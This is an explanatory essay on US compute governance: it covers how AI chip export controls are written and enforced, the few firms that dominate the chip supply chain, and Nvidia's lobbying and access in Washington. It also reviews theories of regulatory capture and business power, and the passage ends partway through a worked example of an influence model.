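# Compute governance when the firm it depends on also lobbies against it

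## What is compute governance, and why does it depend on a few firms?

Compute governance means controlling computing power to influence who builds and runs advanced AI systems, and on what terms. "Compute" refers both to the processing power that trains and runs these systems and to the chips that supply it. For example, a government might require cloud companies to report very large training jobs, or ban the sale of certain chips abroad. The United States has relied most on export restrictions. It has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and has both tightened and loosened those restrictions since then.

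Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a government with control over chips can identify who can train a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability), steer capacity toward some developers and away from others, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. They do not think controlling compute is enough. A narrow military system can be dangerous on modest hardware, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so any limit on hardware becomes less effective over time.

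### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

An AI developer needs training data, learning algorithms, compute to run those algorithms, and people who can combine all three. Sastry and colleagues rated each of these, along with the finished model, on four properties that affect whether a government can regulate it. The ratings are based on their judgement rather than on measurements.

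| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is detectable because frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, with power and cooling to match. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. Epoch AI, a research group with no legal power to inspect sites, was tracking 86 of them by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers* page. More than half was still outside the tracker,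 and finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it. Sastry and colleagues concede that a government needs the owner to monitor and report this.

Excludability is the ability to keep someone from using a thing. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and a chip busy with one user's work cannot do another's at the same time. Data and algorithms have no such limit. Once a researcher has downloaded a paper, they can copy it for almost nothing, even if the publisher takes the original down. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

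Chips are also quantifiable. An inspector can count them, and each has a rated speed, memory capacity and connection bandwidth. Talent has no comparable measure. A scientist's citation count, for example, is a poor guide to what that scientist could build.

The last property, concentration, supports the others, because a regulator can watch a handful of sellers far more easily than hundreds. It is also the property most likely to fade. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) bases the case for governing compute on the first three properties alone and treats concentration as a temporary opportunity that is already shrinking.

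### From the lithography machine to the cloud

The chain begins with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands was the only company making them when Sastry and colleagues surveyed the industry in 2024. EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor cannot appear quickly. Some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without it, though significantly less efficiently.

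ASML sells its machines to foundries, which make chips designed by other companies. Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share at 73%. Both TSMC figures cover all chips, including those in phones and televisions, so they understate its share of AI chip production. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of AI, TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. TrendForce found no spare capacity in the second quarter on the production lines for AI server chips.

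An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies share nearly all of this market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (the shares are rounded and total 101%). Their ranking can change quickly. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, but the investment bank Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook it in the third quarter. Bernstein puts Samsung's sales at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, according to Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026).

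Nvidia, an American company, designs AI chips and has TSMC manufacture them. By the end of 2025, its chips accounted for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Sastry and colleagues cite a higher figure, "over 90%", but that is Nvidia's share of graphics processors for data centres, which excludes the custom chips Google and Amazon design. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Nvidia's share has fallen. Custom chips still depend on much of the same supply chain. Epoch AI notes that TSMC also makes the processors Google develops with the chip company Broadcom.

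A few very large buyers end up with most of the finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total, mostly in its own chips, while the other four relied mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. In the wider cloud market, which includes ordinary storage and web hosting, Amazon had 26% in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

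The tightest bottlenecks in this chain are ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. The US government can regulate them only by persuading their governments to act or by extending US law abroad. Nvidia has stronger competitors than either, but it is an American company selling an American design, so US officials can regulate it directly.

### How a US export control works

An export control forbids selling an item abroad or requires a government licence for the sale. The legal basis for the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly US defence bill. For years before that, presidents had used emergency powers to keep export controls in force. The Act sets out purposes and procedures but lets the executive branch choose which items to control. In practice, the Bureau of Industry and Security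 (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, makes that choice.

BIS lists controlled goods by number in the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods that others may buy freely. An exporter has to check the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, so they can apply to a plant in Taiwan.

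If a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which shares the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. They have 30 days to recommend approval, conditions or refusal. When the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials, and an agency that loses there can appeal, ultimately to the president. BIS also publishes a review policy for each kind of case, such as a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", which leaves the outcome open. An administration can therefore loosen a control without going to Congress by rewriting the list entry, softening the review policy, or approving more applications.

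Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, a measure of speed:

**total processing performance = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation**

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by bit length cancels out that advantage. If the results differ between bit lengths, the rule uses the highest one. BIS's October 2023 version of the rule set the main threshold at 4,800.

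Take two Nvidia chips. The H20, a cut-down model for the Chinese market, performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

296 × 8 = 2,368

That is just under half the threshold. The H200, a far stronger chip whose sale to China Washington first barred and later permitted, performs about 1,979 trillion:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H200's score is therefore more than three times the threshold and nearly seven times the H20's. The 2023 rule also had a lower tier for chips with high performance for their area, and one of its cut-offs was 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below that cut-off, and it scored 32 points under. The formula leaves out memory, where the H20 was strong, and fast memory matters a great deal for running a trained model. BIS can tell a company directly that it needs a licence for a particular product, and in April 2025 it did so for the H20, despite the chip's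 low score.

### What the government needs from the firm

BIS needs a lot of help with a rule like this from the company it restricts, starting with technical facts. Nvidia's published specifications for the H200 list twice the speed used in the calculation above, because they assume a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, and the rule does not count that shortcut. An engineer can work out the difference from a data sheet, but an outsider would find it much harder to know what a chip still in development will do, or which change to a threshold would catch it.

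Even basic sales figures are hard to get. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia ships by dividing its revenue by likely prices. For Nvidia's Blackwell generation, this method gave about 2.5 million chips up to October 2025, not counting China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the number at 3 million. The difference of about half a million chips is more than enough for two of the 200,000-chip systems that led the world in March 2025.

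BIS also wants to know who is buying, and whether a distributor in a third country is a real business or a front for diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a buyer or country it isn't licensed for. Nvidia knows more about this than any official, but its knowledge is incomplete because companies such as Dell and Supermicro build and sell many of the servers that hold its chips. Sellers also do most of the daily compliance work, from screening buyers to refusing suspicious orders. Ansari points out that the chip controls depend on verifying the end user after the sale and detecting diversion through other countries, but provide no means of doing either.

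Lastly, the government may need the product to change. Nvidia has redesigned chips around the rules. It sold the A800 and H800, variants of its A100 and H100, in China until BIS barred those sales in October 2023, and then introduced the H20. Epoch AI estimates that such chips accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI chip sales while they were legal. A redesign could also help the regulator, for instance by letting it check a chip's location or use, but only the chip's designer can build such a feature into the silicon.

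Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are chokepoint firms, meaning that the whole supply chain needs what they sell and few or no others can supply it. A government that controls what a chokepoint firm may sell gains power, called chokepoint leverage, over everyone who needs the product. If a hundred companies made advanced AI chips, a ban would be close to unenforceable, but no single chipmaker would have much influence in Washington. A ban can work when there is one dominant seller, but that seller has billions of dollars at stake in the ban's terms and holds much of the information that officials need to write and enforce it.

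The worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulated firm steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. If officials loosen a chip control because they have concluded for themselves that it hurts American industry more than it slows China, that is not capture, even if Nvidia benefits. Anyone alleging capture has to show that the company's efforts changed the decision and that the change harmed the public. People who disagree about the purpose of chip controls will also disagree about whether the public was harmed.

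## How much political power do these firms have?

Few American companies have as much at stake in the chip rules as Nvidia, but it isn't one of the biggest lobbyists in Washington by disclosed spending. Nvidia spent $1.25 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Meta, which buys Nvidia's chips, spent nearly $6 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Anthropic, an AI developer that wants tighter chip controls, also outspent Nvidia, with $1.97 million.

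### What the companies disclose

US law requires a company with its own lobbyists to report each quarter roughly how much it spent on lobbying, which issues and bills the lobbyists worked on, and which parts of the government they contacted. The company doesn't have to say which side it took or how much it spent on each issue. Nvidia (2026), for example, reported $1.29 million for the first quarter of 2026. That sum covered energy, competition policy, defence and export controls. Under export controls, Nvidia listed three chip bills and the next National Defense Authorization Act.

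Nvidia's lobbying spending grew quickly but unevenly in 2025. Axios reports $940,000 for the first quarter and $620,000 for the second, Legis1 reports $1.9 million for the third, and Quiver Quantitative reports $1.44 million for the fourth. These add up to $4.9 million. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) gives a slightly higher total of $4.97 million.

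In July 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again. This was one of the company's biggest successes, and it came just after the quarter in which Nvidia spent the least on lobbying that year. Axios noted at the time that Nvidia was winning in Washington while spending less than other tech giants.

Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent at most about $10 million on lobbying in 2024. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, counts about $37 million in lobbying by the three companies since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. That leaves about $18 million for 2024 and 2025 together, of which Nvidia and Anthropic alone disclosed $8 million in 2025.

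The table shows the first half of 2026, in millions of dollars. The second-quarter figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The first-quarter figures, except Nvidia's, are calculated from the growth rates in that article or from the half-year totals in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
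|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 7.0 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | about 4.4 | 4.36 |
| Google | about 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | about 2.4 | 2.69 |
| Anthropic | about 1.6 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | about 1.0 | 1.20 |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again spent the most on lobbying of any big technology company in the third quarter, $5.9 million. POGO reports about $7.5 million for Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, 22% more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may be adding the income that outside lobbying firms report from these clients, so its figures aren't comparable with the table. Companies don't have to report on the fourth quarter until January 2027.

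Sources also disagree about Google's second-quarter spending. Issue One gives $5.3 million, while The Next Web gives $3.57 million. Issue One's figure is for Alphabet, which owns Google and other companies such as the self-driving car company Waymo. The most likely explanation is that Issue One added separate filings by other Alphabet companies. If it had instead added payments to outside lobbyists, its figures for Meta and Nvidia should also be higher than other sources' figures, but they aren't. By either figure, Google spent more than twice as much as Nvidia.

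### What the filings leave out

The spending totals leave out much of the contact that matters most for a technical rule. Nvidia calculates its spending using the tax code's definition of lobbying. For the executive branch, that definition covers contact with the president, senior White House staff, Cabinet members and their immediate deputies, but not with the BIS staff who draft thresholds and review licences. Lobbying law also exempts written answers to specific questions from officials, so if BIS asks Nvidia what a chip can do, Nvidia's written answer could affect the rule without counting as lobbying.

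Money that goes through other organisations is also hard to trace. A shareholder resolution on the website of ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, asks Nvidia to publish its state lobbying costs and its payments to trade associations. According to the resolution, Nvidia names four associations it supported in 2025 but does not disclose how much of its money they spent on lobbying. Intel and Qualcomm publish such payments every year.

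One of these groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association, has been central to the fight over chip sales to China. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to keep the Chinese market open. Teter is a longtime board member of the association and helped direct its lobbying.

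*Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a summary of the CBS investigation, reports that a former official of the association said Teter had co-opted it to fight stricter controls. Three sources said Teter spoke several times a day to top officials, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. These sources are anonymous, and some may have their own quarrels with Teter. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said on the record that the association had been "a very vocal advocate on loosening controls".

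The $10.5 million figure is harder to verify. It is far more than the association has disclosed spending on lobbying in any one year, since its highest total was $1.8 million, in 2025. Nvidia spent nearly $5 million that year, which leaves $3.7 million that Pritchard could not find in the filings. CBS may have counted more than one year. Adding the $2.5 million that Nvidia disclosed for the first half of 2026 and the $450,000 that the Semiconductor Industry Association (2026) reported for the first quarter would bring the total to about $9.8 million.

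An association also lets a company make its case in the name of a whole industry. In September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote to the leaders of Congress to oppose the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The burden would have fallen mainly on Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, but *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act 9.5.25* (2025) presented the bill as a threat to the US semiconductor industry and called it "an unprecedented expansion in scope and intent of export controls". In early 2026 the association was lobbying on eight chip bills, several of which Nvidia did not list in its own filing.

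Nvidia has also hired lobbyists who used to work in government. Turner reports that it had 34 lobbyists, up from four in 2022. Nvidia's filing lists only five, so most of the others probably work for outside firms. Four of the five in the filing have held government jobs. One worked for Michael McCaul, a Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for export control law. The other three came from the first Trump White House, Biden's Department of Homeland Security and the offices of Democrats in Congress.

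### Access, donations and investment

Spending totals hardly reflect the kind of access that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had in 2025. In April he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club, where seats cost $1 million. Connecticut Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025) reported that the administration then dropped its plan to restrict the H20. If the dinner did change the plan, the effect was brief, because BIS imposed a licence requirement on the H20 that same month.

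Two later meetings between Huang and Trump were soon followed by decisions in Nvidia's favor. Huang met Trump at the White House in July 2025, just before the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China. On 3 December 2025 he met Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). Trump was then deciding whether to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and he approved the sales within a week. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the private meetings and wanted Huang to testify publicly under oath (The National, 2025). By July 2026 Huang also sat on a White House advisory council on AI, alongside Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Oracle's Larry Ellison.

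This closeness has since become a liability. After Huang resigned, senior Democrats on two congressional committees began investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. At the start of December 2026, Lutnick was facing questions from senators about Nvidia's sales to China, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026). Teter testified in a closed-door hearing on 2 December.

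Nvidia's donations are less unusual. It gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, but so did Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC* reports that the company has also set up a political action committee, a fund that collects money from employees and gives it to candidates. It can give each candidate at most $5,000 per election. That is useful for getting a meeting, but small compared with the unlimited sums that companies and rich individuals can give to independent campaign groups.

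In April 2025, Nvidia said that it and its partners would build up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. It had good business reasons to do much of this anyway, but the plan gave politicians something to celebrate. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia in Arizona, and Legis1 notes that the state's Democratic senators, Mark Kelly and Ruben Gallego, praised Nvidia's commitment to build AI supercomputers entirely in the United States.

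Nvidia's stock market value also gives it political influence. Axios put that value at $4 trillion in July 2025, which made Nvidia a large holding in almost every American index fund. A rule that hurts its share price lowers the value of millions of retirement accounts the same day. Nvidia doesn't need a lobbyist to point this out, which is one reason a firm with a small lobbying budget can still have a large effect on policy.

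### ASML and TSMC answer to two governments

The US government writes the rules that Nvidia, a US company, most wants to change. ASML and TSMC are harder to replace than Nvidia, but their governments don't make the final decisions on the controls that affect them. Both companies have had more political success at home than in Washington.

In early 2024 ASML feared that Dutch plans to cut tax breaks for skilled migrants and limit the number of foreign students would leave it short of engineers. It told the government it might expand abroad instead. In March the government announced €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and the power grid in the Eindhoven region, where ASML has its headquarters.

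ASML had much less success on exports. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld permission to ship EUV machines to China since 2019. ASML argued against extending the restrictions to its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can also make fairly advanced chips, but the government began requiring licences for the better DUV models in September 2023 and partly revoked a licence a few months later. ASML could still sell less advanced models to China, which provided more than a third of its sales in 2024.

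TSMC's interests and those of Taiwan's government are hard to separate. The government is TSMC's largest shareholder, with about 6%, and Taiwan's economy and security depend on the company. During a severe drought in 2021, officials stopped irrigating large areas of farmland to save water for homes and industry, including chip factories. In 2023, Taiwan introduced a 25% tax credit for research by major technology companies, and TSMC was an obvious beneficiary.

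TSMC has not escaped US export controls. It has kept most of what it needs, but on conditions that the US government can change. In 2020 a US rule forced it to drop Huawei, then its second-largest customer. In 2022 it obtained a waiver that let its factory in Nanjing, China, keep importing American equipment, but the Commerce Department cancelled the waiver at the end of 2025 and replaced it with a licence that TSMC must renew every year. In November 2024 the US government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for its factories in Arizona, where it then planned to invest about $65 billion. TSMC raised that pledge to $165 billion in March 2025, but got no new grants for doing so.

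### US toolmakers want their rivals to face the same rules

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make much of the other equipment in a chip factory. They are American, like Nvidia, but have strong foreign competitors such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. They have therefore mainly asked Washington for equal treatment, so that if they can't sell a machine to a Chinese factory, foreign companies can't either.

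The toolmakers have got part of what they wanted. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in 2023 to impose their own controls, but these were looser than the American ones. When the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would press allies to close the gap. The toolmakers have also kept substantial business in China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists equipment and tools among the parts of the supply chain that remain open to China.

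Applied Materials also gained from a decision that its lobbying may have done little to bring about. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by organisations already on it. Applied Materials said this would cost it $600 million in sales over the following financial year. That November the administration suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce in which China also suspended limits on rare earth exports. China's leverage probably explains the suspension better than anything the toolmakers did.

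### Cloud companies have been on both sides

Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy advanced chips and rent out access to them, so they want to be free to build data centres abroad. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia campaigned publicly against it. Microsoft argued that the limits would push countries such as Poland and Switzerland toward Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule.

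The GAIN AI Act divided this alliance. Microsoft endorsed the bill, and Amazon told Senate staff that it supported it. Both stood to benefit because advanced chips were scarce and the bill would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Both companies spend far more on lobbying than Nvidia, which opposed the bill, but Congress left it out of the NDAA passed in December 2025. The bigger spenders lost to Nvidia here, though this is only one case and the White House also opposed the bill.

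Cloud companies also have an interest in how the law treats rented computing. A Chinese developer that can't import a controlled chip may be able to rent time on one in another country. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control these rentals as well. Nvidia listed the bill in its early 2026 filing, but it could affect the cloud companies more directly, since they would have to find out who their customers are and what those customers are doing.

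### Who lobbies for chip controls?

Some AI lobbying money supports regulating chip exports, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic is the most prominent AI developer in favour of tighter controls, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, and that export controls were among the main subjects it lobbied on.

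Some of Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying on "export controls" was probably about its own products rather than Nvidia's, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its models went offline while it negotiated. Anthropic's lobbying total, like Nvidia's, is also incomplete. It excludes the $20 million Anthropic gave in February 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that supports chip controls among other AI policies. That donation was more than six times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in all of 2025.

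Anthropic argues that chip controls protect national security and give democracies more time to make AI safe. The controls would also help its business. Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, often by giving their models away, and would find it harder to keep up with fewer chips. Anthropic also rents its compute, so it benefits if chips that might have gone to China go to American data centres instead. But lobbying for the controls puts it in conflict with Nvidia, one of its suppliers, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

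Officials hear from well-funded companies on both sides, including Anthropic and Nvidia. Each has private information and a commercial reason to present it selectively, though that motive doesn't make its case wrong. The supporters of chip controls with the least to gain financially are national security specialists, some AI safety groups, and members of Congress from both parties, such as Warren and the Republican senator Tom Cotton. The members of Congress can hold hearings and write bills, but none of these supporters have Nvidia's sales records or chip designs.

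## Why would a government give way to the firm it relies on?

The US government can forbid Nvidia from selling a chip and punish it for disobeying. Nvidia has no such power over officials, so it isn't obvious why they would back down. Economists and political scientists have offered several explanations since the 1960s, mostly based on studies of industries such as trucking, oil and farming. Few involve bribery, and in some, the government gives way without the firm having to ask.

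### How a state uses a chokepoint

Companies build chokepoints for commercial reasons, and governments find a use for them later. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* that international finance, communication and production tend to run through a few hubs. One is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange cross-border transfers. A hub attracts users because it already has many users, or because its size makes it cheaper than its rivals, and users soon find it difficult to leave.

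A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut other countries off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs domestic institutions that can make the company running the hub cooperate. The United States and its allies could do both with financial messaging. With the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for making them shut other countries out.

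BIS can bar chip sales to any buyer it names, but it often can't find out where the chips end up.

Farrell and Newman's theory is about power between states, but a government's reliance on a company also gives that company some power over it. If Nvidia lost its lead to a Chinese rival such as Huawei, the US government would lose its chokepoint too. Officials who want the controls to last therefore have a reason to care about Nvidia's sales, and Nvidia can argue that a ban on selling to China destroys the advantage that makes the ban work. That argument is weak if Chinese companies would replace Nvidia as fast as they can whether or not it sells to them, because the sales would then do very little to protect its lead.

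### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Everyone in a large group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, so most people leave the work to others. George Stigler built on this argument to explain why producers usually beat consumers in politics (ProMarket, Stigler Center, 2021).

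Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, claimed that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His leading example was the American quota system for oil imports, which raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year and was worth half that to the industry. The cost came to only about $25 a year for each American, too little to make most people study oil policy, let alone campaign against it. A politician who refused such favours to ten industries would face well-funded opposition from all of them and get little thanks from anyone else.

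Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that every US state set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found higher limits in states with more farm trucks and better roads, and in states where rail journeys were longer on average, so trucks threatened the railways less. These three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His tests on occupational licensing gave weaker results, which he admitted were not robust.

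He also suggested, only as a plausible conjecture, that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign. Chip exports fit this well. Nvidia would collect most of the profit from looser rules, so it has little reason to wait for someone else to lobby. The main downside of looser rules is a somewhat higher chance that China's military or its AI developers gain dangerous capabilities. Almost everyone bears that risk, and nobody can calculate their share of it.

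The theory explains less well why the controls exist. Stigler regarded burdensome regulations as exceptions, and Nvidia didn't seek a ban on selling its own products. A later essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of Stigler's article. Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now identify it with the term. The losers from looser chip rules are also not all unorganised, since Anthropic and some cloud companies have lobbied against loosening them.

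### Free labour for allies

Lobbyists mostly talk to politicians who already agree with them. If they changed minds or bought votes, they should spend their time on undecided politicians instead. Hall and Deardorff (2006) set out to explain this pattern in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. They found the evidence for vote-buying mixed at best. One study they reviewed estimated that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill with extra contributions of just $180, which Hall and Deardorff suggest is implausibly little to pay for a vote.

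In Hall and Deardorff's account, legislators are short of time. A member of Congress cares about many issues and has a small staff, while a lobbyist may work on one issue for years. The lobbyist can give an ally free policy analysis, draft amendments, speeches and counts of expected votes. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, because the politician has to contribute some staff time to use it, which leaves less time for other issues. The politician then does more for the lobbyist's cause without changing her mind about anything.

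This account concerns legislators, but BIS makes most decisions about chips. Hall and Miler (2008) extend the account to members of Congress who intervene in an agency's decisions. Such interventions take time and expertise and usually bring the member little reward, so a lobbyist's help can determine whether they happen. A letter to BIS about a delayed licence might begin as a company's memo. Politicians can also invite this help, and *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019) models how they sometimes act to induce a lobby to contribute.

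This kind of lobbying doesn't require money. Hall and Deardorff's theory also explains why politicians make time for think tanks that can't offer donations. National security specialists can help supporters of chip controls in the same way that Nvidia's lobbyists help opponents, if enough of those specialists understand the chips.

### Facts that only the firm has

A regulator can also help a firm by keeping quiet. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole model a Congress that relies on an agency to supervise a firm. The agency sometimes discovers something Congress can't see, such as that the firm's costs are lower than it claims. If the agency reports this, Congress will impose tougher terms. If it says nothing, the firm keeps the extra profit and can afford to reward the agency's officials, perhaps with jobs later. Congress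 can't tell whether the agency hid something or found nothing.

Laffont and Tirole conclude that an interest group has more power when it benefits from Congress's ignorance. A working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making* contrasts this with the view that regulation goes to whichever group would pay most for it. A company that wants to keep a fact secret may prevail over a richer group that wants it published. Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to reduce what interest groups can gain or lose from the regulator's decisions. For example, a government might pay a supplier closer to its actual costs, so that the supplier gains less by hiding them.

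With chip controls, this problem starts earlier, because BIS often doesn't have the fact at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources all make AI prone to capture. Officials who recognise how little they know turn to people who know more, and those people often work for the dominant companies. Nvidia, for example, probably has better data than any official on what Chinese customers would buy if they couldn't buy its chips, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. It could benefit without lying, by answering exactly the question an official asked and volunteering only the figures that helped its case.

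### Power without lobbying

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business would have a privileged position in a market economy even if it never lobbied. Private companies decide where to invest and how many people to hire. Governments can't order them to do either, but voters blame governments when jobs disappear, so officials try to keep companies confident even when companies don't ask. Political scientists use the term structural power for the influence a firm has because the economy or the state depends on it. A president who worries about what a chip ban will do to retirement accounts is responding to Nvidia's structural power, even if Nvidia never lobbies against the ban.

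The idea is hard to test because when officials anticipate a company's wishes, there is no meeting or donation for researchers to find. It can also overstate how often governments give way. They sometimes impose rules that large companies strongly oppose, as the United States did with chips in 2022.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) suggests that whether business wins depends partly on whether voters are paying attention. In his comparison of the politics of corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, managers usually got their way while the public ignored the issue. Politicians had little to gain from mastering a technical subject and tended to defer to the managers' expertise. Once voters cared, politicians had a reason to take a position of their own.

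If Culpepper's theory is right, Nvidia should do best on obscure questions, such as how to calculate a chip's performance, and worst on whether to sell powerful chips to China at all. Its two best-known successes of 2025, permission to sell the H20 and the H200 there, don't fit neatly because both decisions were front-page news. The theory may work less well when a company needs to convince only the president and he is willing to take the criticism.

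### Money or beliefs? A worked example

A simple model can compare the value of paying officials with the value of changing what they believe. Grossman and Helpman's *Protection For Sale*, circulated in 1992 and published in 1994, treats trade policy as something that interest groups bid for. Each group offers political contributions that depend on which policy the government chooses, and takes the other groups' offers into account. The government maximises what *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* calls "a weighted sum of aggregate welfare and contributions", so the highest bidder doesn't necessarily win.

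With one firm and one export control, this becomes:

**value to the government = C + aW**

C is the firm's payments, and W is the total welfare of everyone, including the firm. The weight a measures how much officials care about a unit of welfare compared with a unit of payment. Suppose that lifting the control would give the firm a profit of P and cost everyone else L. Total welfare then changes by P − L. If L is larger than P, society loses overall, and the government will lift the control only if the firm makes up for the loss:

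**smallest payment that suffices = a(L − P)**

The firm will pay at most P, because paying more would leave it with no profit. The numbers in the table are invented, and P is 10 throughout.

| Weight on welfare (a) | What officials believe L is | Payment needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | Control falls |
| 10 | 12 | 20 | Control holds |
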